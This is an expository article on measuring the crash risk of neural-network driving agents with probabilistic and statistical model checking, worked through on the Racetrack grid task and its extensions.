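# Checking the Safety of Learned Decision-Making Agents in Risky Tasks with Model Checking

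## Learned agents, risk and what model checking computes

Model checking is a group of computer science methods for systematically calculating whether a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. In probabilistic model checking, the model includes chance events and the result can be a number, such as the probability that a message arrives within five milliseconds or that a vehicle hits a wall. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* dates the first algorithms to the 1980s and the first industrial-strength tools to the 2000s. Engineers have since applied them to wireless protocols, power management and models of biological processes. More recently, researchers have applied the same tools to agents trained by machine learning.

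An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. An engineer can read the rule in a hand-written controller, but a learned policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many numerical weights set by training. Nobody can tell from reading those weights what the agent will do on a wet bend. Model checking instead places the agent inside a mathematical model of its task and calculates how often the task ends badly. The result applies to a real vehicle only as far as the model resembles the road.

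### What training aims at

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives the current state of its environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the weights of the network so as to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

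The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward has about 37% of the weight of one received a hundred steps earlier. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and favours agents that reach their goal soon.

Designers of training often choose rewards more to get the agent to learn at all than to reflect how bad a crash would be. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, trained neural networks to drive in Racetrack, a simple driving task on a grid. They gave 100 for reaching the goal and between −20 and −50 for hitting a wall, with a discount factor of 0.99. They chose these values from experience, because agents learned to stand still or drive in circles under harsher penalties and to crash quickly under milder ones. The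 −20 is therefore a training aid and should not be read as a judgement that five crashes cancel out one successful trip.

### From a decision process to a Markov chain

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, one of which is the starting state; a set of actions; and, for each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, a probability $T(s,a)(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything that matters for the future. For example, a car's state must include its speed as well as its position, because both affect what happens next.

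An MDP therefore combines choice with chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's game with both, First Orchard, to teach the model checker Storm. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. On most turns, a die roll determines whether they pick a particular fruit or move the raven one step forward. They can choose which fruit to pick only when the die shows a basket. The full game has about 22,500 states.

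In an MDP as it stands, the question "how likely is a crash?" has no single answer, because the answer depends on the choices. A fixed policy $\pi$ settles them. In each state $s$ the agent takes the action $\pi(s)$, and the probability of moving on to $s'$ becomes

$$P_\pi(s,s') = T(s,\pi(s))(s').$$

If the policy gives a probability for each action instead of choosing one, the corresponding formula averages over the actions, weighting each by its probability. Either way, no choices remain, and the result is a purely random process called the induced Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability.

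The construction requires only the neural network's output for each state, not its weights, so it works equally well for a large network, a decision tree or a handwritten rule.

### Two properties: "eventually crashed" and "not crashed until goal"

Model checkers require the property being checked to be written in a formal language. For Markov chains, the standard language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express the probability that a statement about a whole run of the system is true. Most experiments on learned agents need only two such statements.

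"Eventually crashed", written $\Diamond\, crashed$, holds for a run if any state in the run is a crash state. "Not crashed until goal", written $\neg crashed\ U\ goal$, holds if the run reaches a goal state and no earlier state is a crash state. Here $\neg$ means "not" and $U$ means "until". "Eventually" is a special case of "until" because $\Diamond\, crashed$ means the same as $true\ U\ crashed$, where $true$ holds in every state.

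A complete PCTL property adds a bound on the probability. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that must reach a goal without colliding with anything. The property $P_{\leq 0.01}(\Diamond\, collision)$ requires a collision probability of at most 1%. The property $P_{\geq 0.99}(\neg collision\ U\ goal)$ requires a probability of at least 99% that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. One can also omit the bound and compute the probability itself, which is usually more informative than a yes or no.

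A robot that never moves meets the bound on collision probability but fails the bound on goal probability, since both probabilities are zero. Gros and colleagues call goal probability the stronger quality because an agent can avoid crashing by idling. Where a crash or an arrival ends the run, the probabilities of crashing, of reaching the goal and of going on forever without either add up to 1. A report that gives only one of them doesn't show how the remainder is divided between the other two.

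To calculate such a probability, let $x_s$ stand for the probability of reaching the goal without a crash when the run starts in state $s$. Then

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if success is certain from } s,\\ 0 & \text{if success is impossible from } s,\\ \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\, x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last line is recursive. The chance of success from an undecided state is the average of the chances from each possible next state, weighted by how likely the system is to go there. Each undecided state has one such equation, and together they form a system of linear equations. The equations for the crash probability have the same form, with crash states taking the value 1.

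The calculation would fail without the zero line. A parked car that stays where it is with probability 1 gives the equation $x = x$, which any number solves. Model checkers therefore find which states can reach the target and set the others to 0 before doing any arithmetic.

Kwiatkowska and Parker solve a chain of six states in this way. Success is certain or impossible from four of them, which leaves two unknowns. From one of the two remaining states, the system stays put with probability 0.1, moves to a state where success is impossible with probability 0.1, and moves to a state where success is certain with probability 0.8. If $x$ is the probability of success from this state, then $x = 0.1x + 0.8$, so $x = 8/9$. The other is the starting state, from which the system moves to the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state where success is impossible. The probability of success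 from the start is therefore $0.9 \times 8/9 = 0.8$.

### Fast and slow driving on ice

An invented example shows how the choice with the higher expected return can also be the riskier one. A car comes to an icy stretch. If it drives fast, it crosses in one step with probability 0.95 and crashes with probability 0.05. If it drives slowly, in each step it reaches the far side with probability 0.1, crashes with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays on the ice. The reward is 100 for reaching the far side and −20 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99, all within the range that Gros and colleagues used.

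The fast policy finishes in a single step, so discounting does not touch it. Its expected return is

$$0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 20 = 94.$$

The slow policy's return $V$ includes the discounted value of still being on the ice one step later:

$$V = 0.1 \times 100 - 0.001 \times 20 + 0.899 \times 0.99 \times V,$$

which gives $V = 9.98/0.10999$, or about 90.7. Judged by return, fast driving is better.

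The fast policy's crash probability is 0.05. For the slow policy, the reachability equation is $x = 0.001 + 0.899x$, so $x = 0.001/0.101$, about 0.0099. The slow policy therefore crashes in roughly 1% of runs and reaches the goal in 99%, compared with 5% and 95% for the fast policy. The slow policy narrowly meets both requirements in Gross's robot example, while the fast policy, which perfect training would still produce, fails them by a wide margin.

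The discount accounts for the difference. The slow car spends about ten steps on the ice on average, and each of them shaves 1% off the reward at the end. Changing the reward settings changes the ranking, though it leaves the crash probabilities where they were:

| Crash reward | Discount factor | Return, fast | Return, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.99 | 94.0 | 90.7 |
| −50 | 0.99 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
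| −200 | 0.99 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| −20 | 1 (no discount) | 94.0 | 98.8 |

On this stretch of ice, the designer could fix the rewards by setting any penalty above about 100, which puts the slow driver ahead. But a penalty that large is well outside the range in which Gros and colleagues got their agents to learn, and harsher penalties left their drivers standing still. Gross makes the more general point that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on the probability of a collision.

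If the agent gets no reward for reaching the goal, only −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, its expected return without discounting is exactly minus the crash probability. With discounting, the two are only close, because a later crash counts for less. At a discount factor of 0.99, the slow driver's return would be about −0.0091, while its true risk is 0.0099. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), which deals with agents that observe only part of the state, cites a proof that discounted rewards cannot represent safety objectives exactly. It adds the positive result that maximising the return becomes equivalent to maximising the probability of staying safe as the discount factor approaches 1, so in theory reward can approximate safety to any desired accuracy. However, an agent trained on this reward alone would have no incentive to move towards the goal.

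The return and the probability of meeting the requirement can differ even without discounting. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its rewards from the formal requirement, with more reward for meeting it by a wider margin. When the task involves chance, the return still gives only a loose bound on the probability of meeting the requirement, because a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails can score higher than one that always succeeds narrowly. Even when both measures are probabilities, a policy that maximises one may not maximise the other. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues calculated that the policy with the best chance of winning gathers all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy optimised for gathering cherries.

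A hand-made example proves that the policy with the highest return and the policy with the lowest risk can differ, so crash probability is worth measuring separately. The example doesn't show how often this happens in practice or how large the difference in risk gets. For a particular trained network, the only way to find out is to measure its crash probability.

A model checker can also analyze the MDP without fixing a policy and compute the best probability any policy could attain, which gives a baseline for the agent's result. On the ice, if the only options are fast and slow, the lowest possible crash probability is 0.99%, which the slow driver attains. If an agent crashes in 5% of runs, about four percentage points are therefore due to its policy, and the rest is unavoidable.

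### Exact calculation and simulation

There are two ways to get the crash probability of an induced Markov chain. Exact probabilistic model checking builds the chain and solves its equations numerically. Statistical model checking simulates many random runs and uses the share that end in a crash as an estimate, with a margin of error.

Exact calculation covers every possible run, including the very rare and the very long. It also tends to give the answer for all states at once, so one calculation shows where on the track the agent is in danger. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, so ten quantities with ten values each make ten billion combinations. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) considers it unlikely that this problem will ever be adequately solved for all systems.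 Fixing the policy helps, because the checker then needs only the states that this particular agent can reach. Even so, a model of a single car on a coarse grid can still have many states. The Racetrack models of Gros and colleagues start in the millions of states and reach almost 150 million on the finest grid. Another option is to group similar states into a smaller model, called an abstraction, but this gives bounds instead of a single number.

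"Exact" also means exact only up to numerical precision. Large systems of equations are commonly solved by value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly feeds it through the equations. For the slow driver, starting from 0, the successive values are 0.001, 0.0019, 0.0027 and so on, rising towards 0.0099. A common rule is to stop once the values change by less than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the procedure stops at 0.0019, about a fifth of the true risk. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that this stopping rule can produce arbitrarily wrong results, and that researchers have since developed repairs for many settings. A method is sound if its stated guarantee holds in every case its assumptions cover, and value iteration with this stopping rule is not sound. Settings are usually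 much stricter than in this example. Storm's default precision is one millionth, and when Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1 as a demonstration, the computed best chance of winning the orchard game dropped from 0.63 to 0.58.

Simulation avoids the state explosion because it never builds the full set of states. It keeps only the current run in memory, however large the model, and the runs are independent, so many processors can share the work. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an early overview, notes that the approach also extends to systems with infinitely many states and to black boxes that one can run but not inspect. However, the system must be purely random, with no open choices, so an MDP needs a policy before it can be simulated. A trained agent is such a policy, and Gros and colleagues use its neural network to make each choice during the simulated runs. They call this deep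 statistical model checking (DSMC).

Simulation introduces statistical error. In a thousand runs on the ice, the fast driver would crash around 50 times and the slow one around 10, with some random variation in both counts. That is enough to tell the two apart. A thousand runs would be useless for an agent that crashes once in a million runs, because the likely count is zero, and the number of runs needed for a given level of confidence becomes a problem in itself. Simulation also gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Budde and colleagues define a sound statistical method with 95% confidence as one that gives an interval containing the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, so any single interval may be wrong.

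Simulation also has trouble with runs that do not end. An agent driving in circles never crashes and never arrives, so the simulator has to stop the run at some point. Gros and colleagues set the limit at 10,000 steps. Exact calculation needs no such limit because its equations account for runs of every length.

In practice, the choice between exact calculation and simulation depends mostly on whether the induced chain fits into memory. If it does, exact calculation is the better use of effort. Otherwise, simulation is often the only option.

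### One decision and a whole run

Much of the research on verifying neural networks examines a single use of the network, checking whether a given output can occur for given inputs. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) observed that most of the work looked at single uses, as in image classification, and left out the sequence of decisions that a policy makes. Little had changed three years later. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) sort the existing methods into step-wise ones, which analyse one decision, and multi-step ones, which analyse how decisions and the environment affect each other over time. Only three of the methods in their overview are multi-step.

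Their example of a step-wise question involves a robot that steers by laser distance sensors and can go forward, left or right. An obstacle stands directly ahead. The property to verify is that the network does not pick "forward" for any sensor reading within a given distance of the true one. A verifier either proves this for the whole range of readings or finds a reading that violates it. Answering the question requires no model of the environment, and existing tools can do it directly. The answer also covers a continuous range of inputs, which simulation could not test exhaustively. These advantages explain why step-wise methods are the more mature.

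But to write a step-wise property, someone must already know which action is unsafe in which state. This is easy for the robot in front of the obstacle. It is harder on the ice, where either action can end in a crash and only the probabilities differ. When a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop, no action is safe, because the agent made the bad decision several steps earlier, in a state where it may have looked harmless.

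Small risks also add up. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run because its errors compound. The slow driver's crash risk of 0.1% per step becomes about 1% over the whole crossing. If the car had to drive on the ice for a thousand steps at the same risk per step, its probability of crashing would be about 63%.

Conversely, a network may make a terrible decision in a state that its own earlier decisions keep it from ever reaching. A step-wise check correctly flags this as a fault in the network, but the fault adds nothing to the crash probability. How much a bad decision matters depends on how often the agent reaches states where it would make that decision, which depends on the rest of the policy and on the environment.

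A crash probability is therefore a multi-step quantity, and calculating it takes both the network and a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main bottleneck of multi-step verification, since reasoning about whole runs quickly enlarges the set of states. They also note that the field has no standard benchmarks for it, because the dynamics, the uncertainty and the requirements over time are difficult to model. Measuring the risk of a learned agent starts with choosing or building a task in which that agent can fail.

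## Racetrack: a driving task in which the agent can crash

Racetrack, the task on which Gros and colleagues trained their drivers, began as a game for pencil and squared paper. Players draw a track with a start line and a goal line and take turns moving their cars from grid point to grid point. On each turn, a car repeats its last move, which the player can change by at most one square horizontally and one vertically. Slowing down from high speed therefore takes several turns, and a player who enters a bend too fast leaves the track. People were playing it by the 1960s, and Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973.

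In *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming*, Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995) made the game a test problem for planning algorithms, which compute a good policy from a model of the task. They added a chance that an acceleration fails, as it might on a slippery road, and drew track maps that researchers still use. Verification researchers later took up the task because it is an MDP that resembles driving. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) included several Racetrack maps among their benchmarks.

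In some versions of the planning problem, a crashed car returns to the start with zero velocity, so a crash only delays the car, but in the version that Gros and colleagues check, a crash ends the run.

### The rules of a move

The state of the car consists of its position $(x,y)$, which is a cell of the grid, and its velocity $(d_x,d_y)$, the number of cells it moves per step in each direction. An action is an acceleration $(a_x,a_y)$. Each of its two parts can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes nine actions. If the action takes effect, the new velocity is

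$$(d_x',d_y') = (d_x+a_x,\; d_y+a_y).$$

If the action fails, the velocity doesn't change. Either way, the car then moves by the resulting velocity to $(x+d_x',\, y+d_y')$. Gros and colleagues set the probability of failure to 20% in most of their experiments.

Suppose the car is at (5,5) with velocity (2,1) and the agent brakes by (−1,0). With probability 0.8, the velocity drops to (1,1) and the car moves to (6,6). With probability 0.2, the braking fails, so the velocity stays at (2,1) and the car moves to (7,6). If there is a wall at (7,6), braking has a 20% risk of a crash.

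No other action is safer, because all nine fail with the same probability and a failed action always takes the car to (7,6). If the driver chose to leave the velocity unchanged, the car would certainly hit the wall. If the driver made a mistake, it was at least one step earlier, in arriving at (5,5) at that speed.

A move also counts as a crash if the car hits a wall on the way to a free cell. To detect this, the model replaces the straight line of each move with a sequence of cells and checks every one. From (5,5) with velocity (3,1), the cells after the start are (6,5), (7,6) and (8,6), so the car crashes if there is a wall at (7,6), even if (8,6) is free. Leaving the grid also counts as a crash.

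Gros, Hermanns and colleagues explain in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model* that this check had to be repaired. The original rule generated one point for each unit the car moved horizontally, so a car with velocity (1,3) got only one point, at the end of its move, and could jump over a wall. A model checker would have reported no error, but its crash probabilities would have been too low. The repaired rule uses the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances.

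### The maps and the formal model

Gros and colleagues use three of the maps from 1995, called Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. They enlarge a map without changing its shape by replacing every cell with a square of $N \times N$ cells. Doubling the resolution of Barto-big, for example, turns a map of 30 by 33 cells into one of 60 by 66. Each neural network learns to drive on one map.

They wrote the task in JANI, a file format for models of systems with choice and chance. Several model checkers can read it, including Storm and the Modest Toolset, a software collection that contains both an exact and a statistical model checker. A JANI model consists of automata, small machines that move between a few locations and exchange signals. Racetrack needs two of them:

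- The vehicle automaton stores the position and velocity as four whole numbers, together with two yes-or-no values for "crashed" and "reached the goal". It has one outgoing edge for each of the nine accelerations.
- The collision automaton receives the start and end of a move, works through the cells in between and returns "valid", "crash" or "goal". After "valid" the vehicle is ready for its next action. After either of the other two it enters a location from which no further move is possible.

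The map is a fixed table of cells, and the files for different tracks differ only in that table. No file describes a driver, so each can be used both to test a trained network and to find the best possible way to drive.

### Why a test task needs risk

Some popular test tasks for reinforcement learning contain no danger. In MountainCar, an agent has to get a car out of a valley by accelerating left or right, and the worst that can happen is that it runs out of time. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) measured a trained agent that reached the top in every run. That result doesn't show how the agent would choose between a fast route and a safe one, because MountainCar doesn't involve that choice. In the video game Breakout, which they also tested, the player can lose a ball but has five lives and can keep scoring after losing one. A crash in Racetrack is irreversible, so an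 agent can't make up for it by driving well afterwards.

Racetrack also forces a trade-off between speed and safety. Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall with three free cells in between, and the agent brakes at every step, with the usual 20% chance of failure. At speed 1, the car crashes only if the brakes fail four times in a row, which has probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. At speed 3, the brakes must work three times in a row for the car to stop in time, so it crashes with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$.

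| Speed towards the wall | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 48.8% |

But at speed 1, a straight of 30 cells takes about three times as long as at speed 3. Discounting favours driving faster, and a safety check should show how much risk an agent accepts to do so.

Even at speed 1, a car moving towards a wall can crash, because every attempt to brake or turn might fail. On a track with bends, therefore, no policy is guaranteed to reach the goal. This makes the task a harder test for a measuring method than a task with a perfect solution, where any crash would prove a fault in the agent.

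In Racetrack, a car can avoid all risk of hitting a wall only by staying parked, but then it fails the task because it never reaches the goal line. Trained agents sometimes do idle. One of the *PyDSMC* experiments used a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal cell while avoiding three randomly moving obstacles. The agent had a measured collision probability of zero, but it reached the goal in only 49% of runs. Its runs lasted 112 steps on average, and Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until time ran out.

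### How the crash penalty shapes the driver

In Racetrack, cars also parked or drove in circles when Gros and colleagues tried crash penalties above the range they eventually chose, 20 to 50. Penalties below that range led to quick crashes.

A short calculation shows why a large penalty can stop an agent from driving at all. Standing still earns exactly 0. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent that sets off reaches the goal and $1-p$ the probability that it crashes, and let $c$ be the size of the penalty. With 100 for reaching the goal and no discount, setting off is worth $100p - c(1-p)$, which is more than 0 only if

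$$p > \frac{c}{100+c}.$$

With a penalty of 20, the agent must succeed in more than 17% of its attempts for driving to be better on average than standing still. The threshold rises to 33% for a penalty of 50 and 67% for a penalty of 200. A competent driver easily exceeds these thresholds on most tracks, but an untrained one does not. In one training run on the Ring map, where every attempt began at the start line, the agent first reached the goal after about 17,000 attempts. Until then it had received only penalties, so nothing in its experience favoured driving over standing still, and a larger penalty discourages driving more strongly.

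The quick crashes under small penalties are harder to explain, because crashing on purpose is never the best option with these rewards. Even a penalty of 1 is worse than the 0 for standing still, and the discount favours crashing late over crashing early. The agents must therefore have failed to find the best policy for their rewards, probably because a small penalty is hard to distinguish from the errors in a half-trained network's estimates, so they learned little caution from it.

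Both failures make it difficult to express "do not crash" as a reward. According to *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a web page by CPEC, the German research centre behind much of this work, safety objectives typically give rewards that deep reinforcement learning cannot learn from, so designers have to train on a substitute. The Racetrack penalty is such a substitute.

### Is Racetrack too much of a toy?

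Even researchers who advocate using Racetrack call it a toy. In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues divide automated driving into three stages. A vehicle first perceives its surroundings, then predicts what others will do and assesses the risks, and finally decides how to move. Racetrack covers only the last stage, in a very simple form. The car is alone on the track and has no sensors, but always receives its exact position and speed. There are no speed limits or other traffic rules, fuel is unlimited, the road and weather never change, and space and time are divided into coarse steps.

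Such simplifications seem to matter. *MetaDrive*, a driving simulator far more realistic than Racetrack, can generate endless road maps by combining pieces such as curves and roundabouts, and it adds simulated traffic. In experiments for *TrafficGen* (2022), agents trained on these maps had a very low success rate on scenarios taken from real roads. *TrafficGen* is a method for making scenarios from real data, so its developers had an interest in this result. Still, if driving skill did not carry over from MetaDrive to real road scenarios, a crash probability measured on a grid of 30 by 33 cells can hardly be evidence of how likely a real car is to crash.

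Baier and colleagues present Racetrack as a laboratory for studying trained agents and the methods for checking them under controlled conditions, and they propose removing its simplifications one at a time. This is a reasonable defence of Racetrack for testing methods. If a method for measuring risk fails to expose a bad driver on a small track where the right answer is available, nobody should trust it on a larger problem. Success on the small track is much weaker evidence that the method will work elsewhere. The networks of Gros and colleagues receive 15 numbers, all of them correct: position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the way to the goal. A network that drives from camera images would need an additional model of how each situation looks to the camera, which they left to future work. Racetrack therefore doesn't show whether the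 method would still work with perception included.

### Adding traffic, obstacles and a limited view

The same research groups have since made some of the repairs. Baier and colleagues describe versions of Racetrack with tarmac, sand and ice, with different engines, and with fuel tanks of different sizes. They also describe a separate lane-changing task, in which the agent overtakes slower traffic and sees only the area around its own car.

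Gros, Groß and colleagues, in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), describe ProcGrid Traffic Gym (PGTG) as an extension of Racetrack with the same nine accelerations. A program builds each map from 16 kinds of tile, such as straights, turns and crossings, each 9 by 9 cells, and ensures that a route exists from start to goal. The agent gets a new map for every training run, so it can't memorise a track. A route finder marks the way with intermediate goals, as a navigation device would, and the agent must get through the local traffic without an accident.

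The road surface and the traffic introduce randomness. According to the PGTG documentation, an ice cell sends the car in a random direction with probability 0.1 by default, and sand stops it with probability 0.2. Broken road causes a flat tyre with probability 0.1, which slows the car for the rest of the run. The risk applies to every such cell the car crosses, so a move over two cells of broken road has a 19% chance of causing a flat tyre. The other cars keep to the right-hand lane, move one cell per step and turn at random at crossings.

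| Missing from Racetrack | In PGTG |
|---|---|
| Other traffic | Present, at a constant slow speed |
| Traffic rules | Traffic lights, with a penalty for driving through red |
| Sensing | A limited view of the map, but without errors |
| Varying road and weather | Ice, sand and broken road, but no weather |
| Fuel | Still missing |
| Continuous space and time | Still missing |

PGTG also addresses the problem of the agent staying parked. The default crash penalty is 100, twice the largest that Gros and colleagues used in Racetrack, but the agent earns part of its reward at each intermediate goal. This gives it some incentive to drive long before it can complete a whole route. Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues (2026) describe this in *PGTG* as a way to separate safety from exploration, in which an agent tries unfamiliar actions. Designers can also turn on a penalty for standing still or revisiting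 a cell.

### What a known optimum is worth

These additions make it harder to compute the best possible result, which an exact model checker can still supply as a baseline on a Racetrack map of moderate size. If the agent's crash probability from (5,5) is 20% and the baseline is also 20%, no driver could have done better from there, and the search for the fault should move to earlier decisions. Without the baseline, the agent's 20% could equally be due to bad braking.

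Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar case for artificial tasks in general. They argue that common test tasks mix several kinds of difficulty and have no known best result, which makes it hard to tell why an algorithm fails. They built tasks with known optimal policies, so they can calculate exactly how much worse each decision is than the best one. They can also vary one property at a time, such as how rarely the agent receives a reward.

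Exact optima become harder to calculate as the task grows, even without traffic. D'Argenio and colleagues gave Racetrack a second objective, borrowed from another test task, and looked for the best trade-offs between the two. Exact checking took 52 minutes on a version of Ring with 28 million states and failed to finish within an hour on a version of Barto-big with 59 million. Their method, which tries randomly chosen policies in simulation, needed at most 20 seconds for the Barto-big version. But random trials can show that a result is attainable but can't rule out a better one. On most of the Racetrack maps small enough for an exact comparison, the policies the method found got the worst possible score on the quality measure.

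Traffic makes the problem much worse, because each additional car multiplies the number of states. PGTG is also an ordinary program with no formal model. A statistical model checker can run it and count crashes, but an exact one needs a list of states and probabilities, which PGTG doesn't provide.

People then have to judge which crashes were avoidable. Gros and colleagues gave 68 students recorded PGTG runs and asked them to sort dangerous situations into types, such as avoidable accidents, unavoidable accidents and accidents caused by the road surface. Half of the students had a visualisation tool that highlighted critical moments. These students gave about 15% more correct answers than the others when finding examples of each type, but their advantage in classifying seven given situations was not statistically significant.

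The agent that Gros and colleagues tested on PGTG hit a wall in about 8% of runs. Simulating more runs can make this estimate arbitrarily precise, but it cannot show how many of those crashes a better driver would have avoided.

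## Estimating the crash risk of neural Racetrack drivers

Gros and colleagues studied neural networks trained to drive on the three Racetrack maps from 1995. They estimated by simulation how often each network fails and calculated exactly how often the best possible driver would fail. They presented their method, DSMC, at a conference in 2020, and their 2022 article adds a large study of how much computing it takes. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022), a dissertation by the team member who programmed the method, covers the same experiments in more detail and reports a few different results.

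### How a simulated run works

Each driver uses a small neural network that takes 15 numbers describing the car's situation, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units each, and outputs nine numbers, one for each acceleration. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the network's roughly 5,800 adjustable numbers so that each output approximates the return the car can expect if it chooses the corresponding acceleration now and follows the network afterwards. The driver chooses the acceleration with the highest output.

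DSMC connects this network to the formal model of the track. One step of a simulated run goes as follows:

1. The simulator, a program called modes in the Modest Toolset, holds the current state of the car, say position (5,5) and velocity (2,1). It passes this state to the network.
2. The network returns an action, say (−1,0), which means braking horizontally.
3. The model supplies the possible outcomes and their probabilities, here 0.8 for a move to (6,6) and 0.2 for a move to (7,6). The simulator picks one of them at random accordingly.
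4. If the car has crashed or reached the goal, the run ends. If not, the simulator returns to step 1 with the new state.

Over many simulated runs, the share that end in a crash is the estimated crash probability, and the share that reach the goal is the estimated goal probability.

The model is the only source of randomness in this procedure, because the network always returns the same action for the same state. An engineer can therefore make the road more slippery in the model and retest the same driver without retraining it.

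Training software usually runs in Python and modes is written in C#, so Gros and colleagues exported the trained weights to a file and rebuilt the network inside modes, which only has to evaluate it. Klauck describes a later version of modes that can also exchange states and actions with any outside program.

The method needs a model of the task that a computer can execute. Mazouni and colleagues name this as its main requirement and note that the implementation accepts only models in the JANI format. Writing such a model takes modest effort for a car on a grid, but it would be the larger part of the work for most real tasks. PyDSMC relaxes the requirement by working with ordinary simulation programs, but it does not provide the exact optimum.

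Klauck also describes MoGym, a toolbox that trains agents directly on a JANI model and then checks them on the same model. Using one file for both ensures that the agent is tested on the task it learned, but does not protect against an error in the file itself, which would affect both training and testing.

If a model contains choices made by someone other than the agent, such as another driver, the software warns the user and makes those choices at random, with equal probabilities. The resulting crash probability holds for traffic that behaves randomly, and it could be much higher if other drivers made the worst possible moves.

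### Actions that are not available

In many models, some actions are available only in some states. For example, a lift on the top floor can't go up. But a network that controls the lift has an output for "up" in every state, and that output can be the highest even when the lift is at the top. The model then has no next state, because it doesn't define what "up" would do there.

Gros and colleagues call a state stalled if the network picks an action that is unavailable there. To handle stalling, they add one extra state to the model and one extra action that leads to it. The simulator takes this action whenever the network picks an unavailable one, and the run then stays in the extra state forever, without crashing or reaching the goal. Stalling therefore lowers the probability of reaching the goal, but it may make the crash probability look better. One can also measure the probability of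 stalling separately.

They considered an easier solution, taking the available action with the highest output. They decided against it because the analysis is meant to measure how good the network is, and choosing an unavailable action is a sign of low quality that this solution would hide. Training can't easily remove the problem either, because guaranteeing that the network only picks available actions leads to optimisation problems that are difficult to solve even for much simpler learned classifiers.

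Whether stalling should count as a failure depends on whether the finished lift has a layer of ordinary code that discards impossible commands and takes the next best one. If it does, the network and that code together are the agent, so a safety check should test them together, and counting stalls would make the lift look worse than it is. If it doesn't, nobody knows what the lift will do when the network gives an impossible command, so the run should be recorded as a failure.

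In the Racetrack model, all nine accelerations are available on every move. A driver that makes no progress is therefore more likely to have stopped or to be driving in circles than to have stalled in this sense.

### What the settings allow one to conclude

Gros and colleagues set the permitted error to 0.01 and the confidence to 95%. If the estimated crash probability is 0.08, for example, the true one should be between 0.07 and 0.09. Their limit of 10,000 steps per run is far more than a driver needs to finish. Klauck describes recorded runs on Barto-small, some of which took 44 steps on average and 65 at most. A car still on the track after 10,000 steps will almost certainly never reach the goal, and the software can count the run that way.

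According to Klauck, the simulator needed fewer than 512 runs for the easiest starting cells and more than 16,000 for the hardest.

An error of 0.01 is small enough to distinguish a driver that crashes in 5% of runs from one that crashes in 50%, but too large to measure the risk of a driver that rarely crashes. On the published maps, the colour for the safest cells stands for an estimated crash probability below 0.002, and the next colour for anything up to 0.01. A cell with an estimate of 0.001 could have a true crash probability of 0.01, ten times as high, and still be within the permitted error, so the difference between the two safest colours means little.

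The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately, so on average up to five of every hundred cells on a map may have an estimate that is off by more than 0.01. A single odd cell may therefore be an error of this kind, but a patch of twenty neighbouring cells with a high crash probability is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Crash probability by starting cell

To find out where on a track a driver is in danger, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of a crash when the car starts at rest on each free cell, then coloured the cells by the result. For each map they used the network with the highest return in training, which is the one an engineer would have chosen from the training results alone.

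For the driver with the best training result, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on Barto-small, the smaller of the two Barto maps. On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the track.

Klauck reports different crash probabilities for what appears to be the same experiment. They are mostly below 0.1 on Barto-big and above 0.25 on significant parts of Ring. Klauck is an author of both texts, and neither explains the difference, which could come from a different set of trained networks. The drivers fail on Ring by either account, but the crash probability on Barto-big is best treated as unsettled.

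Even if the lower crash probabilities for Barto-big are correct, they don't mean that its driver is good. On Barto-small and Ring, Klauck found that practically every run ended in a crash or at the goal, so the map of goal probabilities was the inverse of the map of crash probabilities. This didn't hold on Barto-big, where the car neither crashed nor reached the goal from many cells in the first half of the track. A low crash probability there can therefore mean that the car fails to finish, not that it drives safely to the goal.

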